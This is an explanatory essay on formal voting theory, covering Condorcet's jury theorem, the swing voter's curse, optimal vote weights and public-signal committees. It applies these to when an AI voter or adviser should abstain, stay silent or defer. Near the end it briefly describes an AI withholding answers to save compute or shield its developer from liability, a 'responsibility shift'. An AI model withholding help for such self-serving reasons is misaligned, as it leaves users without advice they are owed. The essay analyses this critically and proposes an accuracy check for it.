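# When AI advisors should withhold a recommendation: what formal voting theory says

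## The question and the voting theory it rests on

Voting theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual votes into one decision. One branch, which goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet, studies how often a group will find the right answer when there is one. In the 1990s, economists and political scientists added the problem of the voter who knows less than the others and might serve them better by abstaining. The same problem now arises for AI systems, because people consult them before deciding, and developers poll several models and take the majority answer.

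Suppose a hospital committee of seven must choose between two pump suppliers, one of which will prove more reliable. Each member, judging alone, picks the better supplier 65% of the time. An AI has read the same kind of material and leans slightly towards one supplier. Such leanings are right 55% of the time. Should the AI give its opinion? Even an opinion that is better than chance can make the committee less likely to choose the better supplier, depending on how it enters the decision.

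### States, signals and a common interest

In the standard model, the *state* is the unknown fact that determines which option is correct, here which pump is more reliable. Each voter receives a *signal*, a piece of evidence about the state, and the signal's *accuracy* is the probability that it points to the correct option. The option with more than half of the votes wins. *Group accuracy*, which economists call efficiency, is the probability that the group's decision is correct. *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) uses a version of this model in its experiments in which the two states are equally likely beforehand. Every voter gains 1 if the decision matches the state and 0 if it does not, so the two mistakes are equally bad.

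Those payoffs assume a *common interest*, meaning that everyone in the group would choose the same option if all knew the state. Members can still disagree sharply before the vote because their signals differ. The assumption rules out *partisans*, who want one option whatever the state is. It also requires some fact that makes an option correct, and in politics that is often unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a presidential election, where the correct choice might be the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. The model fits a jury or a panel of doctors reading a scan better than it fits an electorate.

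### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet published his theorem in 1785. It has two conditions: every voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. If both hold, the accuracy of a majority rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. For an odd number of voters *N*, the probability of a correct majority is

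P(N) = Σ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways of picking *k* voters out of *N*. Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum takes in every *k* large enough to make a majority. For seven voters with *p* = 0.65, the chance that exactly four are right is 26.8%. For five it is 29.8%, for six 18.5% and for all seven 4.9%, which adds up to 80.0%.

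| Accuracy of each voter | One voter | Seven voters | Fifteen voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 80.0% | 88.7% |
| 55% | 55% | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 35% | 35% | 20.0% | 11.3% |

If each voter is more often wrong than right, the theorem's conclusion reverses, and a large group will almost surely choose wrongly. Wolitzky's MIT lecture *Information Aggregation and The Wisdom of Crowds* (2022) has a short proof that shows why the dividing line is at *p* = one half, where *p* is each voter's probability of being right. When two voters join an odd-sized group, they can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. The earlier votes then cancel except for one deciding vote. The probability that this vote is wrong and both newcomers are right is (1 − p)p², and the probability that it is right and both newcomers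 are wrong is p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger, and the newcomers therefore make the group more accurate, exactly when *p* is above one half.

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it does not guarantee that their errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that errors can still be correlated because voters have read the same witness reports or learned the same methods. If the shared evidence is misleading, adding voters will not help, so a very large group is only about as accurate as the evidence its members share. Such correlated errors are a particular worry with panels of AI models.

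### What one weak vote does

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all voters are equally accurate, but the AI in the example is less accurate than the committee's members. *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* (Feld and Grofman, 1984) examines how an extra voter changes a majority's accuracy, counting a tie as right half the time. We can use its method to answer the question about the pumps if the AI casts an eighth vote.

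That vote can matter only when the seven members split four to three. In 26.8% of all decisions, they split this way and the four are right, so a mistaken AI vote turns a correct decision into a tie. In another 14.4%, the four are wrong, and a correct AI vote turns a mistake into a tie. An AI that is right 55% of the time therefore does harm in 12.1% of decisions and helps in 7.9%. Because a tie counts as half a correct decision, group accuracy drops by about two points, from 80.0% to 78.0%. The AI's vote would raise group accuracy only if the AI were right more than 65% of the time, which is the accuracy of a single member.

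If one member falls ill, the AI casts the seventh vote. The six remaining members would be right 76.5% of the time if they settled ties by flipping a coin. The AI's vote settles ties instead, and because the AI is right 55% of the time rather than 50%, group accuracy rises to 77.7%. As Feld and Grofman note, adding any voter who is better than chance improves a group with an even number of members, even if the new voter is the weakest in it.

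Simple majority voting gives less accurate voters the same weight as more accurate ones. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives the best rule for independent voters whose accuracy is known, which is to weight each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. In its example, two members of a group of five are right 90% of the time and the other three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right just under 88% of the time, while the two stronger members alone are right 90% of the time. The group does best, at about 93%, when the three weaker members decide only if the two stronger ones disagree. Excluding the weaker members is therefore better than counting everyone equally, but it discards useful information.

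For the hospital committee, the rule would give the AI about a third of a member's weight. That is too little to overturn even a four-to-three majority, so with ideal weights the committee's accuracy would stay at 80.0% whether or not the AI voted. Real groups can rarely use these weights because they don't know how accurate each member is.

### Pivotal votes

A vote is *pivotal* if it changes the outcome, given how the others voted. In a committee of seven, a member is pivotal when the other six split three to three, which happens 23.5% of the time if each is right 65% of the time. Otherwise, both of her possible ballots lead to the same decision, so if she cares only about the decision, she has no reason to prefer one to the other. She should therefore work out which ballot would be better if the others had tied, taking into account what a tie would imply about their evidence, and cast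 that one. She can do this without seeing anyone's vote.

Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, used this reasoning to challenge the older proofs' assumption that people vote sincerely, each for the option her own evidence favours. They showed that sincere voting by everyone need not be rational, even when the voters share a common interest. Wolitzky gives the example of a jury that decides by majority. Everyone starts out thinking guilt 70% likely, and each juror then gets a private signal that is right 65% of the time. Suppose one juror's signal points to innocence, and the others vote by their signals and tie. Their evidence cancels out, which leaves her with the initial 70% and her own signal. Together these put guilt at about 56%, so she should vote to convict, against her signal. In the hospital committee, neither supplier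 is the favourite beforehand and the members are equally accurate, so a tie among the others leaves a member with only her own signal, and sincere voting is rational. When some voters know more than others, a poorly informed voter who breaks a tie may cancel a better-informed vote, which is the idea behind the swing voter's curse.

Economists disagree about how far real people reason this way. Wolitzky calls the matter controversial, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections. Voters may be unable to do the calculation. They may also care about voting honestly for its own sake, and in a large electorate, where any one vote is very unlikely to be pivotal, even a slight preference for honest voting will outweigh the strategic motive. Theorists still treat pivotal reasoning as standard. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*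 (2026), for instance, defines a juror's cutoff as the signal at which she would be indifferent between the two verdicts if her vote were pivotal. The objections are weaker for an AI than for a juror, because a developer can build the calculation into the system's voting rule, at least when there are decent estimates of the other voters' accuracy.

### Voter, group adviser, private adviser

So far the AI has had a vote, but more often it only gives advice, either to a whole group at once or privately to many voters who consult it separately. A mistaken AI with a vote adds only one wrong ballot, but a mistake in advice to a whole group can sway many votes at once, because that advice is a *public signal*, evidence that every voter receives.

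Private advice can spread mistakes in much the same way if one system gives the same answer to everyone who asks. Grofman and colleagues report a theorem about a group in which each member copies one opinion leader with a fixed probability and otherwise judges for herself. Suppose everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time, and each voter has a one-in-five chance of copying the leader. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if she judges for herself and judges correctly, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. This is below one half, so a large group makes the same mistake as the leader. The group's accuracy therefore stays at 60%, whereas without the leader it would be close to 100%.

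*Withholding* is the general term for not giving a recommendation, which an AI can do in several ways. *Abstention is* not voting in a count where one could have voted. *Silence* is giving no advice to people who will decide or vote themselves, as when a model declines to read a difficult scan. *Deferral* is passing the question to a particular person or system, as when the model sends the scan to a named radiologist.

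Abstaining, staying silent and deferring have different effects. If an AI has one of eight votes and abstains, the other seven votes don't change. If an AI advisor stays silent, people still have their own signals, and they may look for other advice, which could be better or worse than the AI's. The value of deferring depends on the accuracy of the person or system the AI defers to.

In every case, the test compares the group's accuracy with and without the AI's recommendation, for the same voters and the same kind of question. Kawamura and Vlaseros made this kind of comparison in the laboratory, between committees that received an expert's signal and committees that had only their members' private signals. The result depends on how people use the advice as well as how good it is. An adviser who is right 90% of the time lowers the group's accuracy if voters who would have reached 95% by themselves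 copy the adviser instead, while one who is right 55% of the time raises it if the group uses the advice only to break ties.

An AI adviser that withholds a recommendation cannot be wrong, and if the group then chooses badly, the blame falls on the people who voted. Withholding is a *responsibility shift* when it lowers the adviser's share of the blame without making the group's decision more accurate.

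## Models of a poorly informed voter: when abstaining helps the group

The case against giving the hospital's AI an eighth vote assumes that the AI knows how accurate the seven members are and that all of them vote. Voters usually know less. They may not know how many better-informed people are voting, whether some of the others are partisans, or what other poorly informed voters will do. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) worked out how a poorly informed voter should act under this uncertainty, and much of the later theory starts from their answer.

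Feddersen and Pesendorfer proposed that a voter who knows little may prefer to leave the decision to people who know more. They wanted to explain, among other things, why people who are already in the voting booth leave part of the ballot blank. In the 1994 Illinois elections, about 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on an amendment to the state constitution. Those who skipped the amendment were already at the polls, so the effort of getting there does not explain their choice. Tiredness does not explain it either, because constitutional proposals come first on the Illinois ballot.

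### Why a voter who is 90% sure should abstain

Their main example is a choice between the status quo and an alternative. All voters agree that the alternative is better if its cost is low and worse if its cost is high. At least one voter knows the true cost, but nobody knows how many do. The others know only that there is a 90% chance the cost is high, so they are 90% sure that the status quo is better.

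Suppose that every uninformed voter chooses the status quo, which looks like the obvious choice for them. If the cost is high, the informed voters also choose the status quo, so it wins unanimously and no single ballot can change the result. An uninformed voter can be pivotal only if someone has voted for the alternative, and only an informed voter who knows that the cost is low would do that. So whenever an uninformed voter is pivotal, the status quo is the wrong choice, and she should vote for the alternative. But if all the uninformed voters switched to the alternative, the same reasoning would apply in reverse, and each would want to switch back.

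If the other uninformed voters abstain, the informed voters decide, and they are always right. One more uninformed ballot could then change the result only by opposing a lone informed voter, which would turn a correct decision into a coin toss. An uninformed voter therefore does best to abstain, even though voting is no burden to her and she is 90% sure which option is better.

The *swing voter's curse* is that a poorly informed voter's ballot tends to matter when it cancels a better-informed one. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil lease of uncertain value, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it, so a sensible company bids less than its own estimate suggests. Both the voter and the bidder should consider what would have to be true for their action to change the outcome.

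The example depends on the guarantee that somebody knows the answer. Without that guarantee, an uninformed voter might be pivotal because no informed voter took part. Feddersen and Pesendorfer note that in an electorate of fixed size, a strong enough initial belief outweighs anything a voter could infer from being pivotal.

### The general model

The full model has two states, 0 and 1, and two candidates, also numbered 0 and 1. It has three types of voter: partisans of candidate 0, partisans of candidate 1, and *independents*, who want the candidate whose number matches the state. Voters know the expected share of each type but not the exact numbers. Each voter learns the state with probability *q*. Everyone can vote for either candidate or abstain, and a coin toss settles ties.

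Partisans vote for their own candidate, and informed independents vote for the correct one. Only the uninformed independents face a real decision. By Proposition 1 of the paper, an uninformed independent who is indifferent between voting for candidate 0 and voting for candidate 1 strictly prefers abstaining to voting for either.

The proof compares the situations in which her ballot matters. Either the other voters have tied, so that her ballot decides the election, or one candidate is a single vote behind, so that her ballot for that candidate creates a tie. Let *r* be the probability of state 1. Let t(z) be the probability of a tie among the others in state z, and let b₀(z) and b₁(z) be the probabilities that candidate 0 or candidate 1 is one vote behind in that state. Compared with abstaining, her gains from voting for each candidate are

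Gain from voting for 1 = ½ { r[t(1) + b₁(1)] − (1 − r)[t(0) + b₁(0)] }

Gain from voting for 0 = ½ { (1 − r)[t(0) + b₀(0)] − r[t(1) + b₀(1)] }

If we add the two gains, the ties cancel:

Sum of the gains = ½ { r[b₁(1) − b₀(1)] + (1 − r)[b₀(0) − b₁(0)] }

Each square bracket now contains the probability that the correct candidate is one vote behind, minus the probability that the wrong candidate is. Informed independents all vote for the correct candidate, so the wrong one is more likely to be one vote behind, and both brackets are negative. The two gains therefore add up to less than zero. If they are equal, both are negative, and abstaining is better than voting for either candidate.

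### Voting to cancel out partisans

Abstaining can hurt the group in this model when informed voters are too few to overcome the partisans. Feddersen and Pesendorfer illustrate this with an electorate in which 36% are partisans of candidate 0, 28% are partisans of candidate 1 and 36% are independents, of whom about one in ten is informed. If all the uninformed independents abstained, candidate 0 would lead by eight points among partisans. The informed independents make up less than 4% of the electorate, so candidate 0 would win even when candidate 1 was correct.

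The uninformed independents do better by casting just enough votes for candidate 1 to cancel that lead. About a quarter of them (8% of the electorate) vote, and the rest (24%) abstain. Their votes offset the partisan gap, so the few informed voters decide the election. In a large electorate, the fraction of uninformed independents who should vote is the partisan gap divided by the uninformed independents' share of the electorate. If the gap is larger than that share, all of them should vote for the candidate with fewer partisans.

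This rule does not depend on the initial odds. Some uninformed independents will therefore vote for the candidate they think is probably worse, to offset the votes of partisans.

With this behaviour, a large electorate almost always elects the candidate it would have elected if everyone had known the state. Sincere voting can do much worse. If candidate 1 were the initial favourite and every uninformed independent voted for it, candidate 1 would get about 60% of the vote in either state. The informed voters would then make no difference, and the election would be no more accurate than the initial guess.

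The result depends on the independents having a common interest. In *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences*, Kim and Fey (2005) added a smaller group of independents who want the opposite candidate in each state. An uninformed member of this group has no reason to leave the decision to informed voters, since most of them want the outcome she opposes. If she is indifferent between the candidates, as the larger group is in Proposition 1, she does better to vote than to abstain. Kim and Fey also found equilibria in which up to two-thirds of the electorate get the candidate they do not want. An AI that abstains in favour of better-informed voters therefore helps its users only if those voters want what the users want.

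### Three voters and two equilibria

Small committees rarely include anyone who knows the answer for certain. In *Let the Experts Decide?*, Morton and Tyran (2008) analyse a committee of three in which one member has better evidence than the other two, everyone knows who that is, and any of the three can be wrong. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 60% of the time, and an AI is one of the weaker members.

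If only the expert votes, the group is right 90% of the time. If all three vote, the group is right when both weaker members are right (36%) or when the expert and exactly one weaker member are right (43.2%), for a total of 79.2%. If the expert and one weaker member vote, both are right 54% of the time and they disagree 42% of the time. A coin toss settles the disagreements, so the group is right 75% of the time.

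| | Other weaker member abstains | Other weaker member votes |
|---|---|---|
| AI abstains | 90% | 75% |
| AI votes | 75% | 79.2% |

The AI should abstain if the other weaker member abstains and vote if that member votes. Both abstaining and both voting are *equilibria*, meaning no member can make the group more accurate by changing only their own choice.

The AI's best choice changes because the other weaker member's choice determines when the AI's ballot matters. If that member abstains, the AI's ballot matters only when it contradicts the expert's. The expert is right in 86% of those cases, so the AI should abstain. If that member votes, the AI's ballot matters only when that member and the expert disagree, and a coin would otherwise decide. The AI cannot see who voted for which option, so the tie gives it no new evidence about the state, but its own signal is right 60% of the time, so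 voting is better than leaving the decision to the coin. Delegating its vote to the expert would be better still, because the expert would then hold two of the three votes and group accuracy would return to 90%.

When the members are closer in accuracy, abstention can be the worse equilibrium. If the expert is right 70% of the time and the other two members 65%, the group is right 74.1% of the time when everyone votes and only 70% when the expert decides alone. But if just one of the weaker members starts voting, group accuracy falls to 67.5%, so the committee can get stuck with too much abstention. Morton and Tyran saw many weaker members abstain in laboratory committees that would have done better with everyone voting.

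We can find the better equilibrium by asking when the two weaker members would overrule the expert. They do so only if they agree with each other and disagree with the expert. Everyone should therefore vote if two weaker members who agree are more likely to be right than the expert is. When *p* is the expert's accuracy and *q* is that of each weaker member, the condition is

q² / (q² + (1 − q)²) > p.

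When two members who are each right 60% of the time agree, they are right 69% of the time, well short of the expert's 90%. If each is right 65% of the time, the figure is 78%, which is above 70%.

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's *Are Two Better than One?* proves a similar result for larger groups. Adding two voters to an odd-sized group makes its majority more accurate if the newcomers, when they agree, are more likely to be right than the best existing member. Suppose the hospital committee's AI were right 60% of the time instead of 55%. Adding it as an eighth voter would still lower the committee's accuracy from 80.0% to 79.0%, but adding two such AIs would raise it to 80.9%.

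Whether an AI should vote therefore depends on what the other weak voters will do as well as on its own accuracy. A developer who controls both weak voters can decide jointly whether they vote, while separately controlled systems would need a rule agreed in advance. The figures also assume that the two AIs make independent errors. If they were copies of one model that always gave the same answer, that answer would be right only 60% of the time, and adding both would do more harm than adding one.

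### Abstention as a substitute for weighting

Simple majority rule lets each person cast only a full vote or no vote, while the ideal weights, log(p/(1 − p)), vary continuously with p. This formula follows from Bayes' rule in a few steps. Standard sources for it are Nitzan and Paroush (1982), *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*.

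Suppose that options A and B are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. A voter with accuracy *p* votes for A with probability *p* if A is correct and with probability 1 − p if B is correct. Her vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides the odds by the same amount. If the voters' errors are independent, the group can combine all the votes by multiplication:

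odds that A is correct = (product of p/(1 − p) over A's voters) ÷ (product of p/(1 − p) over B's voters).

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the odds favour A exactly when the weights log(p/(1 − p)) of A's voters add up to more than those of B's voters. A group that follows this rule always chooses the option the votes make more likely, so no other way of counting the same votes can be more accurate. If one option is more likely to be correct before the vote, the group should require a larger weighted majority to reject it, but each voter's weight stays the same.

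A voter's weight depends only on her own accuracy, but her influence also depends on the other voters' accuracy. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three voters who are right 70%, 60% and 55% of the time. With natural logarithms, their weights are 0.85, 0.41 and 0.20. The two weaker voters together have less weight than the strongest, who should therefore decide alone. If the weakest voter improves to 65%, her weight rises to 0.62. Any two of the voters can now outvote the third, so simple majority rule is best, and group accuracy is about 72%.

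With these weights, an independent vote from someone who is better than chance never makes the group less accurate, because it changes the decision only when it tips the total evidence towards the other option. In the committee with a 90% expert, the expert's weight is 2.20 and each weaker member's is 0.41, so the group is right 90% of the time whether or not the weaker members vote. They have no reason to abstain and don't need to coordinate. Under simple majority rule, abstention is useful as a crude substitute for weighting, since it lets a weak voter have a weight of zero instead of one.

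Weighting can still do harm if a group overestimates an AI's accuracy and gives it too much weight, and the formula can fail badly if the voters' errors are not independent. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which, and we can suppose that the other two are each right 90% of the time. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, and the group should do the opposite of what they recommend. No set of weights produces that rule. Some voters fall into blocs that share errors, as several copies of one AI model would. For such voters, Shapley and Grofman suggest estimating each bloc's accuracy and weighting the bloc as a single voter.

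### Voters with every level of expertise

Few elections use weights, but voters often have some idea of how much they know. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, studies a large electorate in which a citizen's accuracy can be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Each citizen knows her own accuracy and how accuracy varies across the electorate, but not any other individual's accuracy. There are no partisans, and voting takes no time or effort.

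In equilibrium, everyone follows the same rule. A citizen votes for the option her signal favours if her accuracy is above a threshold *T*, and otherwise she abstains. To find the threshold, let P be the probability that a vote for the correct option would be pivotal, and let P′ be the same probability for a vote for the wrong option. A citizen with accuracy *q* helps the group with probability qP and harms it with probability (1 − q)P′. She breaks even when

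q = T = P′ / (P + P′).

The correct option is more likely to be one vote ahead than one vote behind, so a mistaken vote is more likely to be pivotal than a correct one. The accuracy threshold for voting, *T*, is therefore above one half, and some people abstain even though their signals are better than chance.

McMurray shows that the threshold *T* stops rising well before 100% as the electorate grows, even though a citizen who is right 99% of the time will eventually have many peers who know more than she does. Her judgment is still useful because being pivotal in a large election is evidence that an unusually large number of well-informed voters have made mistakes. As the electorate grows, the expected margin of victory grows, but so does the random variation around it, and the extra evidence against a pivotal vote levels off.

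For a very large electorate, McMurray finds that *T* must satisfy

average accuracy of those who vote = T² / (T² + (1 − T)²).

The right-hand side is the expression from the three-person committee, which gives the probability that two voters at the threshold are right when they agree. The least accurate citizen who should vote is therefore one who, when an equally accurate person agrees with her, is as likely to be right as the average voter.

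If accuracy is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the threshold for voting is an accuracy of about 71%, and 59% of the electorate votes. The average citizen is right 75% of the time, so people with accuracies between 71% and 75% should vote even though they know less than average. When only a few people have much expertise, the threshold in McMurray's example falls to about 64%, and 52% vote. He also considers an issue so difficult that nobody is right more than 51% of the time. The threshold is then roughly 50.3%, and 56% vote.

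These levels of turnout are optimal as well as individually rational. McMurray proves that the strategy that makes the group most accurate is an equilibrium and always includes some abstention. Persuading everyone to vote would lower the group's accuracy, and so would discouraging voters who are above the threshold but below average. Each citizen knows which option her signal favours and how reliable the signal is. Her ballot shows only the option. When voting is voluntary, her decision to vote also shows that her signal is fairly reliable, but compulsory voting removes this information.

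The proof does not rule out worse equilibria in some groups, and the three-person committee has one. But McMurray finds only one possible threshold in very large electorates, as long as expertise varies smoothly enough. So the risk that everyone settles on the wrong amount of abstention is mainly in small groups, including panels of a few AI models.

The threshold *T* rises as the people who already vote become better informed, so someone whose own accuracy has not changed may have to start abstaining. An AI that follows this rule would need to vote less often as the other voters improved. It would also need good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. An overconfident AI would vote on questions where it should abstain. Some AI panels already use a confidence threshold of this kind.

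### When votes set shares instead of choosing a winner

Some groups use votes to reach a compromise instead of choosing one option. A legislature elected by proportional representation may set policy that reflects each party's share of the seats, and a committee may split a budget. Every ballot then changes the result slightly, so the usual pivotal reasoning no longer applies. Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray (2014), in *The Marginal Voter's Curse*, show that poorly informed voters should still abstain, and often more than under majority rule.

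In an illustration by Herrera and colleagues, the better option has three of five votes, or 60%. One mistaken vote lowers this share to 50%, and a correct vote afterwards raises it only to four of seven, or 57%. Under majority rule, by contrast, one correct vote fully cancels a mistaken one. A ballot also changes the vote share more when it goes to the option with fewer votes, which is usually the wrong one if the other voters are well informed. Herrera and colleagues call this the *marginal voter's curse*.

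Suppose the hospital committee instead buys pumps from both suppliers in proportion to its votes. With seven members who are each right 65% of the time, the better supplier receives 65% of the order on average. If the AI with 55% accuracy joins as an eighth voter, the average falls to 63.8%. The average would also fall if the AI filled in for a sick member, although its vote helped in that case under majority rule. Adding more members with 65% accuracy would leave the average at 65%.

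When the outcome is an average of the votes, only their average quality matters. If there are no partisans, voters who are less accurate than the average voter should therefore abstain. Their departure raises the average, so others should abstain too. Herrera and colleagues show that turnout then approaches zero as the electorate grows, because the decision ends up with a tiny group of people who are almost never wrong. If there are partisans, more independents should vote, because the vote they offset may be a partisan's. An AI whose answer enters an average should therefore meet a stricter standard before answering than one whose answer counts towards a majority.

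### Abstaining because voting is costly

In all these models, voting takes no time or effort, and people abstain because others know more. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2026) examines people who abstain because voting does take time or effort. Each voter prefers one of two candidates and values getting that candidate at 1. She votes only if the burden of voting, measured on the same scale, is no greater than her estimate of the chance that her ballot will be pivotal. The better candidate is the one most people prefer.

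If voters correctly estimate their chance of casting the deciding vote, that estimate shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. Eventually only people who don't find voting a burden take part. The candidate with more supporters among them wins, even if most of the population prefers the other one, so the majority can no longer rely on Condorcet's theorem.

Real turnout is much higher than this, so Meir and Ghalme consider voters who feel that their ballot matters whenever the race looks close, however large the electorate is. Fewer of them vote when they expect a bigger lead, so elections can settle at a substantial turnout with the candidates almost level. Whether the more popular candidate wins depends on how fast the expected margin shrinks as the electorate grows. She wins almost certainly if it shrinks slowly enough, but the result approaches a coin toss if it shrinks too fast. In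 an intermediate case with 60% support for the better candidate, her chance of winning levels off at about 95% at the stable equilibrium with substantial turnout.

Under the swing voter's curse, the people with the weakest evidence abstain, which makes the group more accurate. But people who abstain because of the costs of voting may know as much as anyone else, so the group can lose good evidence. Making voting easier brings these people back, but it doesn't help someone who abstains because she doubts her own competence. Meir and Ghalme similarly note that a stronger sense of being pivotal is unlikely to cure the swing voter's curse.

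An AI system can abstain because the other voters know more, or to save computing time and avoid a wrong answer that might expose its developer to complaints or legal claims. In the second case, its abstention is little evidence that the other voters know more. A developer can check for this by measuring the system's accuracy on the questions where it abstains. Abstentions that help the group should occur mostly where the system is less accurate than the other voters, even if a mistake there would not harm the developer.

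## Models of an adviser whom every voter hears: when silence helps

An AI that abstains from voting leaves the other votes unchanged, but an AI adviser that stays silent withholds evidence people could have used. This raises an objection to silence that does not apply to abstention, which is that people should never be worse off for hearing free advice they can ignore.

### Free information and a single decision-maker

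The objection is correct for a single rational person. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces the idea to the philosophers Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson around 1930.

Suppose a person must choose an action *j*, and a free piece of evidence could turn out in several ways, *k*. Let f(j, k) be the probability of result *k* multiplied by the expected payoff of action *j* if that result occurs. Someone who looks at the evidence can choose the best action for each result, while someone who does not look must choose one action for all of them. Good's proof rests on the inequality

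Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side, for the person who looks, cannot be smaller than the right, because she can ignore what she finds and act as she would have without looking. It is larger if some result would change her mind. For example, a hospital manager who chooses a pump supplier alone might be right 65% of the time. If an AI with independent evidence is right 70% of the time, she can match that by following it whenever they disagree. If the AI is right only 55% of the time, she can ignore it and still be right 65% of the time.

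In a related result, the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision-maker exactly when the second is equivalent to the first with random noise added. Silence is the extreme case, in which the noise leaves no information.

These results assume that the person knows how reliable the evidence is and reasons correctly about it. They also assume that hearing the evidence does not change what she wants, and that the outcome depends on her choice alone. Silence can help only if at least one of these assumptions fails.

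### Free information in a group

The last assumption fails whenever people vote. When several people's choices determine an outcome, extra information can seem to hurt the person who receives it, because the others may act differently. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that this apparent harm comes from comparing the equilibria of two different games. He places both in one larger game and shows that if only one player becomes better informed, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

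An AI that advises a whole committee informs every member at once. *Positive value of information in games*, by Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, describes a class of games in which all players can benefit from more information. The main condition is that one set of payoffs is best for everyone. A committee with a common interest meets this condition because its members gain or lose together.

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, relies on a similar property of common-interest games. The voting strategies that make such a group most accurate are always an equilibrium, since no member can improve on them by changing only her own vote. Advice cannot lower the highest accuracy the group can reach, because its members can always ignore it.

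A rational committee with a common interest can therefore always make good use of free advice. But the voting game may have several equilibria, and the committee may not reach the best one.

### A committee with private and public signals

Wit (1998), in *Rational Choice and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, studied how rational jurors vote when they all initially lean towards the same verdict. Kawamura and Vlaseros adapt this analysis to a committee that hears an expert. The committee has an odd number of members, *n*, and each has a private signal that is right with probability *p*. All members also see a public signal that is right with probability *q*. The signals' errors are independent, the members do not talk before voting, and nobody can abstain.

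In their main example, *p* is 65% and *q* is 70%. Suppose the hospital committee replaces its AI with one that is right 70% of the time and announces its recommendation to all seven members.

The members cannot all ignore this AI in equilibrium. If everyone votes by her own signal, a member's vote changes the outcome only when the other six tie. Their signals then cancel out, so she has only her own signal and the AI's to go on. When those two disagree, the AI is right 56% of the time, so she should follow it. If the AI were no more accurate than the members, voting by one's own signal would be an equilibrium. A committee could therefore safely ignore the old AI, which was 55% accurate.

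If everyone else votes as the AI recommends, one member can't change the outcome by voting differently and so has no reason to. *Obedient voting*, voting for whatever the public signal favours and ignoring one's own evidence, is therefore an equilibrium for any value of *q*. In this equilibrium, the committee is right exactly as often as the AI.

This equilibrium is quite robust if the AI is more accurate than each member. Kawamura and Vlaseros show that it survives occasional mistakes in voting, as long as members make them equally often whether or not their own evidence agrees with the AI. It also survives a few independent-minded members. In a 2015 version of the paper, they point out that if five of seven members always obey, or nine of fifteen, the AI's choice wins however the rest vote, even if one of the obedient members changes her vote.

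There is also an equilibrium that uses both kinds of evidence. Members whose signals agree with the AI vote for its choice. Members whose signals disagree vote by their own signal with probability

β = (1 − A) / (p − A(1 − p)), where A = (q/(1 − q))^(2/(n − 1)) · ((1 − p)/p)^((n + 1)/(n − 1)),

and otherwise follow the AI. Here β is 93.8% for a committee of seven and 97.5% for one of fifteen. Members should therefore nearly always trust their own evidence, even though the AI is more accurate than any of them. Kawamura and Vlaseros prove that if all members use the same rule, none makes the committee more accurate than this one. In their laboratory committees, members followed the expert far more often.

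### How accurate the adviser must be

If the AI is accurate enough, this mixed equilibrium disappears and obedience becomes the best way to vote. With R = p/(1 − p), the threshold is

q̄ = R^((n + 1)/2) / (1 + R^((n + 1)/2)).

The exponent is the number of private signals that contradict the AI. In a committee of seven where nearly everyone follows the AI, the vote of a member whose own signal contradicts it matters only if three others have voted against the AI. Only members with contrary evidence do that, so, counting her own, there are four signals against the AI. She learns almost nothing from the three votes in the AI's favour, because members cast such votes almost regardless of their evidence.

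Each contrary signal multiplies the odds against the AI by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, so four give odds of 11.9 to 1. They outweigh the AI's recommendation unless the AI is right at least 92.2% of the time. In a committee of fifteen, the member can count eight contrary signals, which give odds of about 142 to 1 and raise the threshold to 99.3%.

Even above the threshold, following the AI is the members' best strategy only if they vote without talking. If they could compare evidence first, a committee of seven should overrule an AI with 95% accuracy whenever six members had signals against its recommendation.

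Obeying the adviser can be better than silence even well below these thresholds. A committee that obeys is as accurate as its adviser, so advice helps only if the adviser is more accurate than the committee's own majority vote.

| | Seven members | Fifteen members |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays silent | 80.0% | 88.7% |
| AI with 70% accuracy advises, best common rule | 80.3% | 88.8% |
| AI with 70% accuracy advises, everyone obeys | 70.0% | 70.0% |
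| Obeying beats silence if the AI's accuracy is above | 80.0% | 88.7% |
| Obeying is the best way to vote if it is above | 92.2% | 99.3% |

In a committee of fifteen, an AI that is right 85% of the time is far more accurate than any single member, but it makes the group less accurate if everyone follows it. An AI that is right 95% of the time would make the group more accurate than if it stayed silent, although the members would still be ignoring useful evidence. Weaker groups have more to gain from a recommendation. If seven members are each right 55% of the time, their majority vote is right only 60.8% of the time, so an AI that is right 70% of the time helps them even if they follow it blindly.

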